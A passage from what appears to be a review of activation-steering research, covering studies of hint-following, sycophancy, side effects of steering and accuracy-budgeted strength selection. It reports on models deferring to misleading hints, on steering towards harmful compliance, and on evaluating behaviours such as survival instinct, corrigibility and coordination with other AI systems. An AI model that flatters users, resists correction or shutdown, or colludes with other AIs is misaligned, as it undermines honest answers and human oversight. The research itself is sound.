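Most of the wrong answers are the hinted option, but Nguyen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that on hard questions models also pick it fairly often for other reasons. Without a hint, Gemma-3 12B got 34% of the GPQA questions right. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the hinted option about 22% of the time even without the hint, which is almost a third of the 71% counted as hint use. On MMLU, where accuracy without a hint was 81%, the same estimate accounts for about 6 of the 32 percentage points counted as hint use.

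This affects the measure of hidden hint use most. If a model works out option C for itself and doesn't mention the professor, the measure still counts that as hidden hint use. A steered run without the hint would help correct for this, but the study didn't include one.

A single judge, the small model gpt-5-nano, identified each final answer and labeled whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and nobody checked its labels against a human's. Steering alters how the text reads, so it could also alter the judge's errors and distort the measured change in acknowledgment. Errors that are equally common with and without steering would largely cancel out. The judge was instructed to count a mention even in a degenerate response, so text looping on the professor's opinion would count as acknowledging it. For the metadata hint, a reference to percentage statistics could count as acknowledgment.

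Researchers also disagree about whether failing to mention a hint shows that the reasoning is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a written explanation always compresses what the model computed, so it may be incomplete without being misleading. In some Llama and Gemma models, more than half of the responses flagged as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger token budget. If a steering vector makes responses longer, mentions may rise for that reason alone, so it would be useful to compare responses of equal length.

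### Accuracy and malformed outputs in the same study

Across the twelve combinations of model and hint on GPQA, accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points. The largest fall in the main results was 7 points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering also increased mentions of the hint the most.

That fall in accuracy looks more like the ordinary errors that steering causes in experiments without hints than an effect of the hint. Hinted answers rose by only 3 points, so other wrong answers must have risen by about 4. If steering had only made the model give the hint more weight, those other answers should have become less common. With 160 questions, each difference amounts to a handful of responses.

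Nguyen and colleagues report an average increase of 2 to 3 percentage points in degenerate responses, such as loops and incoherent text. The increase averages nearly 4 points across the twelve GPQA results and is largest, at 8 points, for Qwen with the grading-code hint, where accuracy also fell by 6 points. Because the study excluded questions with a malformed baseline response, the rate of degenerate responses could hardly fall. The judge did not count coherent responses that were cut off as degenerate, so the rate leaves out some of the responses that gave no answer.

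### How strongly do models follow hints without steering?

Unsteered models follow hints readily, even from poor sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to MMLU questions saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was the answer. The option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They tested Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B on 800 questions each. These models are smaller than most of the steered models.

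They describe the effect of a hint as a shift in log-odds:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + Δ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the hinted option when the prompt has no hint, p′ is the probability when the hint is included, and Δ is the strength of the response to the hint. On average, Δ was about the same for any p between 0.1 and 0.9. The other options lost probability, but the ratios between them stayed nearly the same.

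For Qwen and Gemma, the average Δ was at least 2 when the hint came from the dog, and the professor's hints had a larger effect. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises an option's probability from 25% to 71% (46 points), or from 90% to 98.5% (8.5 points). Because the same reliance on a hint can change hint use by such different amounts, these changes are hard to compare between GPQA and MMLU, or between a model that usually follows hints and one that seldom does. A change in Δ would be a better measure of how steering affects deference.

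The models largely ignored how trustworthy the source was. With a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", Δ was still about +0.44 on average in Qwen and Gemma. Another prompt gave the source's accuracy on four-option questions. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so it should have no influence, and a less accurate one should push the model away from its suggestion. Both models still moved towards the suggested option, even when the stated accuracy was zero. They could use explicit negative information, since a professor's statement that an option was wrong produced shifts of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma.

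Larger models also differ a good deal in how often they follow suggestions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers that conflicted with the models' own; half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Neither model was steered, and there are no comparable measurements of steering's effect on models of that size.

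### Why one response per question is not enough

Guo and colleagues generated 500 responses per question and condition for Qwen and Gemma, and 200 for SmolLM3. A single response doesn't show how likely the model was to choose that option. If the model chose the hinted option, its probability of doing so may have been 40% or 95%, and a steering vector could easily move it from one to the other without changing the recorded answer.

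The standard error of an estimated log-odds is about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of responses. For an option that the model chooses a quarter of the time, this gives 0.73 with 10 responses and 0.10 with 500. The effect of steering on hint-following combines four such estimates, one for each combination of steering and hint. If p is similar in all four, the standard error of the result is twice as large, or about 1.5 with 10 responses per condition and 0.2 with 500. With only ten, a change as large as the entire effect of the dog's opinion would be hard to distinguish from noise on a single question.

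Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, so a study of average effects needs fewer responses per question. Nguyen and colleagues relied on this and used one greedily decoded response per question and condition. However, susceptibility differs widely between questions and is fairly stable for each one, and the average can hide these differences. In Guo and colleagues' work, the shifts produced by the dog and by the friend correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 across pairs of question and suggested option. A vector might raise hint-following on some questions and lower it on others without changing the average, which only repeated sampling of the same questions could reveal.

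### Steering for other purposes can change deference

*SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. It then tested for changes in other behaviours, including sycophancy, which none of the vectors was meant to affect. The sycophancy test used prompts from DarkBench, a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, and GPT-4o judged whether the model agreed uncritically with the user.

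Steering towards harmful compliance consistently made the models more sycophantic, which is a side effect on deference. But this result concerns agreement in conversation, and a model can become more agreeable without becoming more likely to choose option C because a professor prefers it. The abstract's figure of up to 76% degradation covers all the social behaviours tested, including brand bias and attempts to keep the user talking, so it doesn't isolate the effect on sycophancy.

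Steering can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with ready-made vectors for roles such as sceptic and judge, which were not built to target sycophancy. Sycophancy fell as steering strength rose to the chosen setting, although not steadily over the full range. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, and accuracy held up when the user was right.

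Even a vector built to reduce deference to the user may barely reduce it. Shapira and colleagues took the mean activation at the end of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and subtracted the mean for the same questions without the suggestion. They picked the layer, strength and sign that most favoured the correct answer over the suggested one on development questions, then added the vector at the last token of the prompt. The table compares each model with and without steering.

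| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a wrong suggestion or to the user's doubt | 57.4% → 55.0% | 51.3% → 50.3% |
| Gives in when the user wants a particular answer | 57.7% → 40.5% | 73.6% → 68.7% |
| Reverses a moral judgement under pressure | 33% → 66% | 54% → 62% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% → 45.0% | 67.9% → 66.1% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 62.4% → 21.6% | 39.6% → 36.2% |

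In the first row, which is the closest to a planted hint, steering slightly reduced deference in both models. It reduced Llama's deference much more when the user only said which answer they hoped for. Steering had almost no effect on Llama when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. The rate of giving in fell from 84.7% to 83.2% on one group of questions and rose from 83.0% to 83.8% on another.

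The moral judgements are the clearest sign of increased deference in these experiments. The model first judges that someone in a personal dispute was not at fault, the user objects, and the model changes its verdict. Steering doubled the rate of such reversals in Llama. But the same vector reduced Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA by about two thirds, so it evidently did broad damage, which may have led the model to change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the user. Asking the steered model for a second verdict without any objection would show how many reversals the objection caused. In Qwen, where the vector did little damage, reversals rose by only 8 points.

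Where the vector is applied may explain some of these weak results. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared steering in the residual stream with steering in separate parts of each layer. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, steering reduced sycophancy only through a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, and probe directions in the residual stream did not work.

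### Fewer hinted answers may mean less agreement with anything

A fall in hint-following is not always an improvement, because the model may also agree less with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy by having users take each side of a question in turn. On evenly disputed opinions, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other, as it should if the model echoes users less. On settled facts, the model hardly ever agreed with the false side even without steering, so there was little to reduce. Agreement with the true side fell by 20%, making the steered model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. This drop would not show up in a test where the user is always wrong.

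Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off with suggested answers. They compared how often a model adopted an answer from the user with how often it adopted one from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. In the open-weight models, steering and anti-sycophancy instructions that reduced one rate also tended to reduce the other, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.90. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so the models also became less likely to accept good corrections.

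Nguyen and colleagues used only wrong hints in their study. In that setup, a vector that makes the model ignore everything in the prompt except the question would get a perfect score for resisting hints. Adding correct hints would reveal this problem, because the steered model would stop benefiting from those too.

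## Why does steering have these side effects, and can they be predicted?

Two explanations cover most of the side effects. Different properties share directions inside the model, so a vector meant to change one also changes others, which probably explains many of the correct answers that break at low strength. A strong push can also move activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle, which probably explains why text collapses at high strength. Matching each explanation to a steering strength is an inference from separate experiments.

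Side effects are partly predictable. In the most thorough forecasting study, the method predicted before any steering whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker. These predictions were right in 68 to 78% of the cases with the largest predicted effects. But they concern traits such as thoroughness and caution, and it is much harder to predict which questions a model will stop answering correctly.

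### Why one vector moves several properties

Suppose a model had to represent three independent properties, such as politeness, length and certainty, using activations of only two numbers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that some overlap is unavoidable. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. The overlap is spread most evenly when the three lines are 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations one unit along any line then also moves them half a unit along each of the other two, because cos 60° = 0.5.

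The same limit applies to larger spaces. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents more properties than that, so some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps can be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a push along one hardly moves the activation along the other. A weak push therefore has a large side effect only if the properties' directions are related or later layers amplify a small overlap.

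Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage in these terms, as an unintended change in how far the activations point along directions other than the target. If f is such a direction, with length 1, adding αv changes the activation along f by

α(v · f)

According to this formula, the change is proportional to the strength and reverses when α changes sign. The formula applies only at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. Later layers transform the added vector, so two directions that are perpendicular at layer 15 may no longer be perpendicular at layer 20. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* therefore replaces f with the gradient of a later feature, which is the direction in the earlier layer that changes that feature fastest. This works only when the added vector is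 small, because the gradient changes as the activations change.

### How much of a vector is specific to its target?

Liu measured overlap in the medical experiments with a specificity ratio. There were three vectors, for overthinking, factual mistakes and faulty logic, and their average s served as the shared direction. The ratio is the share of a vector's squared length that lies outside that direction:

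specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 − cos²(v, s)

Here proj(v) is the part of v that lies along s. For the overthinking vector, the ratio was 0.119, so 88% of its squared length was shared with the other kinds of error. A refusal vector, which did change the model's behaviour as intended, had a ratio of 0.999.

Part of this contrast comes from the calculation. The average is made from three vectors, including overthinking but not refusal, so some overlap with overthinking is expected. Even three perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a ratio of only 0.67 against their own average. When Liu added refusal to the average, its ratio fell to 0.851 and that of overthinking rose to 0.335, which kept the order the same but shrank the gap from a factor of eight to a factor of two and a half. The calculation does not fully explain the low ratio for overthinking, though. When Liu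 shuffled the error labels 10,000 times, the ratio averaged 0.370 and never fell as low as 0.119.

A low ratio means that the vector resembles those for other errors, but not necessarily that it overlaps with whatever the model uses to answer medical questions. The evidence for that overlap is that accuracy fell when Liu steered along the shared direction or removed the overthinking direction.

Liu suggests checking the ratio before steering, but calls this a hypothesis based on two points. Refusal and overthinking differ in many other ways. The first token largely determines whether the model refuses, while a medical answer depends on hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Liu also steered refusal at later layers and with an α of up to 6, compared with 1.5 in the main medical experiments. Any quantity that differs between the two cases would separate them equally well, and two cases are too few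 to show where a threshold should lie. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three error vectors had an average ratio of 0.414, more than three times the average in Llama, yet steering did not reliably raise accuracy in either model. A proper test would need many vectors with intermediate ratios and a threshold fixed in advance.

### Or does the model need that direction to answer correctly?

Liu also suggests that the overthinking direction may itself be part of correct reasoning, which would explain the results equally well. In that case, any change along the direction is likely to reduce accuracy. A more careful edit could change overthinking or medical reasoning without the other if the two merely happen to share a direction.

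Two results weakly favour the more hopeful reading. When Liu removed a version of the direction adjusted for how activations spread within each class, accuracy fell by 2.1 points, which is within chance, compared with 3.6 points for the original version. The small learned network, trained on the same labels, raised accuracy. But the difference between the two falls could also be noise, and a network that edits each activation differently may help without separating the two functions. Liu concludes that the data are not enough to decide between the readings.

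### What happens when activations leave their usual range?

Ordinary text produces activations that fill only a small part of the available space. Researchers often call this part the activation manifold. The later layers were not trained on activations far from it, so there is little reason to expect them to produce sensible output there. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stronger steering expresses the target concept more but risks leaving the manifold and degrading the text. It also observes that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. The vector in the medical experiments was about a sixth as long as the activation.

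Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They start with a pair of answers to the same prompt, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. If the model gives these answers with probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

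Preference measures the intended effect, while utility is supposed to measure whether the model can still do the task, whether the review is positive or negative.

Xu and colleagues then assume that activations from inputs the model handles well lie near the manifold, and that the later layers read an activation less reliably the further it is from there. They call this reliability validity and model its average as a function of the steering strength:

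D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Validity is highest at α₀, where the steered activation is on the manifold. L sets how far the push can go before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three, so a model can tolerate a push in one direction better than in the other. The two measures then follow

utility = βD(α) + b

preference = (kα + c)D(α) + b′

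where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the model's own direction for the concept, and the other letters are constants. An invented example with α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1 illustrates the behaviour. It uses utility = 6D − 2, converted to a probability in the table, and preference = αD.

| Strength (α) | Validity (D) | Preference | Utility, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% |
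| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 16% |

At low strengths, the intended effect grows almost in proportion to the strength, and the side effects are small. The intended effect peaks at α = 2 and then fades because the later layers can no longer use the added vector. Bas and Novak saw the same rise and fall when they steered Llama towards personality traits.

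Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to measurements from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B for psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of ten other concepts. For vectors made from differences between mean activations, the fitted curves explained 95 to 99% of the variation in preference and 97 to 99% of the variation in utility.

The fit is weaker support for the explanation than it looks. The utility curve has eight adjustable numbers and the preference curve has nine, counting separate values for positive and negative steering, so they could fit many smooth humps. The fit also doesn't use any measurement of how far activations are from the manifold. Utility is an imperfect measure of whether the model's output still works, because it depends on the probability of two particular answers and would fall if the model switched to a third answer that was just as good.

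The model also rules out the shared-directions explanation by assumption. Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction for utility, so that only validity affects utility. If the two directions overlapped, the utility formula would need a term proportional to α, like the one in the preference formula. The assumption may be reasonable for a vector that makes reviews more positive, but it is much less plausible for one built from correct and incorrect medical answers. Xu and colleagues mostly tested traits and styles, and list complex reasoning as largely unexplored.

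Whether a push works may depend on where the activation lands as well as how far it moves. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that activations sit in separate basins and that steering works by moving them between basins. In its test, the push was meant to make the model continue an English text in Chinese. Under this hypothesis, a weak push leaves the activation in the English basin, and a very strong one carries it past the Chinese basin. Because activations start in different places, a strength that works for one prompt can be wrong for another. Even choosing the best strength for each activation did not always work, mainly because some activations came from the middle of an English word.

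### Which explanation fits which side effect?

If shared directions cause the damage, even weak steering should cause some, reversing the vector should roughly reverse the effect, and random vectors of the same length should do much less. If the damage comes from pushing activations off the manifold, any sufficiently long vector should cause it, and the damage should stay small at first and then grow quickly as the vector gets longer.

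Text seems to collapse at high steering strength because the activations are pushed outside their normal range. *Leverage Is Not Reach* found that even steering along the directions of randomly chosen neurons caused an abrupt collapse, and Cheng and colleagues found that broken outputs increased far faster than the steering strength.

The medical breaks are harder to explain by distance. The learned network moved activations by 3.07 units on average, about twice as far as the fixed vector did at α = 1.5, but it broke a smaller share of correct answers. The direction of the move therefore seems to have mattered more than the distance. However, the network learned to move activations towards the average correct response, which may have kept them close to the manifold even though they moved further.

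Other side effects that leave the text readable also seem to occur because the intended and unintended effects share a direction. Gao, Peng and colleagues found vectors that pushed models towards the letter of a multiple-choice answer more than towards its meaning. Siu and colleagues found that steering towards harmful compliance also made models more sycophantic.

Li and Li's results don't fit this division neatly, because random vectors also changed many of their models' decisions about when to call a tool. A random vector can evidently change a decision without garbling the text, perhaps because some decisions were close before steering.

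Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a third explanation, that a small part of the steering vector causes much of the damage. They measured how the probability of a chosen first token responds to small changes in the vector. The probability changes smoothly in most directions, but its response is steeply curved in a few "sharp" ones, where later layers amplify small changes differently from prompt to prompt. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 sharpest directions typically held only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10 to 22% of its length, but accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in next-token probabilities during generation.

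When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, behaviour moved the wrong way on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. These figures are less striking than they sound, because 53% is close to chance and the complete vector itself had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. One might therefore expect part of it to push the wrong way too. The study also measured first-token probabilities, so its results don't show how many correct answers the sharp part breaks. If the explanation holds for answers as well, a vector could break correct answers even if it is short and mostly perpendicular to everything the model needs.

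### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, first measured how steering towards one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 that includes thoroughness, use of examples, empathy and detection of harmful intent. They built difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They ran each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four responses at each strength, and another language model scored every response on all the behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. The slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength gives the size and direction of the side effect.

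The experiments limited the steering strength so that the text did not degenerate. The results therefore mainly show how steering affects text that still reads normally, and they provide little evidence about collapse.

Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the pairs tested in Gemma-3 4B and in about 50% of those tested in the other two models. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3 4B exceeded one point. For example, steering that model to explain policies more clearly also made it take more initiative. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control experiment was small, but it supports the idea that readable side effects depend on the steering direction.

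A single axis explained about 64% of the variation in the effects in all three models. It ran from elaborate responses with initiative, examples and explanations to terse ones. In unsteered responses, the strongest such axis explained only 9 to 10% of the variation, so the pattern seems to come from steering itself. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, and roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the axis.

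This axis could affect correctness, although the study did not measure that effect. More elaborate responses are more likely to hit the token limit, and terser ones may leave out steps the model needs.

To forecast the effects, Ong and colleagues used only responses written without steering, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. They recorded the activations at the layer where they would add the vector and again four or five layers later. They trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer, and fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast for the effect of steering with vector v on that behaviour is

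predicted effect = (Wv) · r

W estimates what the steering vector becomes after passing through the intervening layers, and r measures how much the result resembles the other behaviour.

The table compares forecasts for vectors whose measured side effects were not used to make the forecasts. The numbers are rank correlations between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

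| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for the spread of activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

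The forecast beats vector similarity but is far from the ceiling. It is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. For size, a simpler rule worked better. It ranks behaviours by how much other vectors moved them on average, since some behaviours are easily disturbed. That rule required about 128,000 steered responses per model here, whereas the forecast needs none.

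Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the predicted push with the one they measured by steering the model, the correlations hardly improved. The figures also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise well. Any mistakes by the judge affect the figures too, and its ordering agreed closely with a human rater's on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

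### Why similarity between vectors is a poor guide

Researchers often check whether a vector is safe by computing its cosine similarity to another vector, such as the one for refusal. In tests by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in steering's effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal vector could still affect refusals.

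One reason the cosine between two steering vectors can't reliably predict side effects is that the effects are not symmetrical. Steering Gemma-3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for both effects and must be wrong about one of them when their signs differ.

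Side effects depend on how much the push, as it arrives at a later layer, overlaps with whatever that layer uses to produce the other behaviour. The overlap between the two vectors at the steering layer can't fully explain them, because that overlap is symmetrical and the side effects are not.

Similarity is still useful for predicting a new vector's side effects from those of vectors already tested. As the table shows, vectors that point in similar directions tend to have similar side effects, and the most accurate method was to assume that a new vector has the same effects as the nearest tested one.

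Results are similarly mixed for vectors from sparse autoencoders. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tested 300 features in each of four models, measuring how consistent each feature's effects were across texts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics computed before steering predicted both to some extent, but the best predictor varied. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how much a feature's direction overlapped with those of other features, as expected if shared directions cause the side effects. In Pythia 70M, the spread to other features depended more on the feature's direct influence on the output tokens.

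The predictions were good enough to choose cleaner features in new texts, but the improvement differed by model. The chosen features had more consistent effects in Pythia and disturbed fewer other features in Llama 3.1 8B, but they clearly did both only in GPT-2 small. A rule learned on one model may therefore fail on another. The experiment steered only the last token of short passages, so it doesn't show whether the chosen features also break fewer answers.

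### Can the training examples show that a vector will be unreliable?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at whether the examples used to build a vector can show in advance that it will be unreliable. He built vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 datasets of binary questions about behaviour and personality. Steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3 to 50% across datasets.

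Two measures predicted which datasets would go badly. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference from each individual pair of examples. If the pairs point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. The other measure is how far apart the two sets of examples lie along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

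Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples on that line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. A d′ of 3 means the averages are three standard deviations apart, so the groups hardly overlap. Higher values of both measures were associated with larger intended effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

Better examples may not solve the problem. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was consistently best. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction that a fixed vector could represent.

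These measures predict whether a vector will have its intended effect, but they don't directly predict damage elsewhere. When the intended effect is to make answers correct, a failure can also be a side effect, because pushing a correct answer the wrong way can make it wrong. Liu's medical activations show the same weakness. The spread within each class was two to four times the gap between the class averages, and shifting the activations by exactly that gap moved only 58% of the overthinking responses closer to the correct class.

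It is also unclear how widely the measures apply. Gao, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bas and Novak in which separability did not consistently match steering success.

### Why individual answers are harder to predict

All these forecasts are of averages over many prompts. Attempts to predict the effect of steering on a single question have done much worse. In the medical experiments, the probe's confidence about a question was practically uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). Ong and colleagues found that even their measurements became unreliable at a finer scale. After they subtracted the average effect for each pair of behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, the remaining effects for particular kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data.

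Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that part of this uncertainty can't be removed by building a better vector. For a given prompt, they draw a line from the current activation to one that would produce a fluent response with the target concept. A steering vector built from many prompts will point partly along this line and partly sideways. The length of the sideways part can be estimated, but whether it helps or hinders depends on which concepts make up the difference between the two activations. Different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference, so the difference alone isn't enough to predict the effect.

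Their proof assumes that such differences are sums of fixed concept directions. It covers whether the target concept appears, not whether an answer stays correct. If the same limit applies to correctness, an experimenter could estimate how many correct answers a vector will make wrong, but would still have to run the steered model to find out which ones.

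## How much of the intended effect is left once a limit is set on the damage?

A moderate effect usually survives a limit on the damage, but the limit protects only the abilities it covers. Raj chose steering settings for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that accuracy on three benchmarks would fall by no more than 3 points. Nearly three quarters of those settings kept their effect and the benchmark accuracy on new questions. Across all the limits Raj tried, steering raised or lowered the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points on average. But accuracy on school mathematics, which the limits did not cover, fell by about 10 points.

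### Choosing a strength under a budget

Accuracy usually falls as steering gets stronger, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found on MMLU with a vector for the concept "evil". One way to handle the trade-off is to set a limit on the loss of accuracy and pick the strength with the largest intended effect within that limit. The numbers in this table are invented, and all except the strengths are in percentage points.

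| Strength (α) | Gain in target behaviour | Change in accuracy | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −2.5 | −4.2 |
| 2 | 11 | −6.0 | −8.1 |

The lower confidence bound is the low end of the change's 95% confidence interval, so it is a cautious estimate. With a loss limit of 5 points, the best choice is α = 1.5, and with a limit of 3 points it is α = 1. With a limit of 1 point, the only option is no steering, although the measured loss at α = 1 was below 1 point.

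Raj used this rule with contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and Raj measured the effect as the change in the probability of that answer.

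Raj first picked a layer for each behaviour based only on the size of the effect, and considered accuracy only when comparing strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer. A different layer might have had nearly the same effect with less damage, so these results may understate what the method can do.

Using the relative strength η instead of α can reverse a comparison between models. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) used unit vectors to steer the length of responses. Nearly all responses still ended normally up to α = 40 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only up to α = 4 in Mistral 7B. At the steered layer, the residual stream had a norm of about 267 in Qwen and about 10 in Mistral. Relative to its activations, Mistral therefore tolerated stronger steering, with a limit of η = 0.38 compared with 0.15 for Qwen.

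The protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), with 1,418 to 1,500 questions each. For each one, Raj resampled the questions 10,000 times, always keeping a question's steered and unsteered results together, and took the lower bound L of the change in accuracy. A strength is acceptable under a budget ε if

min(L_MMLU, L_ARC, L_HellaSwag) ≥ −ε

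The rule uses the worst of the three, so a gain on one benchmark can't make up for a loss on another. MMLU often set the limit for Llama 3.1 8B, and HellaSwag often did for the other models.

Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions, which removed any advantage the chosen strength owed to luck. A setting passed if the lower bound of its effect was above zero and the lower bounds for all three benchmarks were again within the budget. Raj did not replace settings that failed.

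### How many settings survived?

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) give 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Kept both effect and accuracy | Share of steered settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

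The last column is more useful for someone who wants to steer a particular behaviour but doesn't yet know whether any strength is acceptable. Under the 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 combinations had no acceptable strength that produced a gain.

The intended effect carried over well to new questions. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept the effect, and all 15 failures involved accuracy. Under the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 kept the effect and 44 kept the accuracy. Across the 109 different settings chosen under any budget, including those that later exceeded it, the average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. The average effect was about 16 or 17 points for Llama 2 and Mistral, and 8 or 9 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

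Qwen2.5 had the smallest average effect but kept the most settings under a 3-point limit on damage, 12 of 14, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral. The order was different under a 1-point limit, where Mistral kept 4 of 5 settings and Llama 2 kept none of 3, but these counts are too small to rank the models.

Damage also depends on the behaviour, so a limit checked for one vector may not hold for another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by about 4 points when it steered towards compassion and about 16 when it steered towards honesty. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that vectors for styles of moral reasoning lowered MMLU scores by only 1 to 3 points over the whole range of strengths.

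### Why a harmless vector can fail a strict budget

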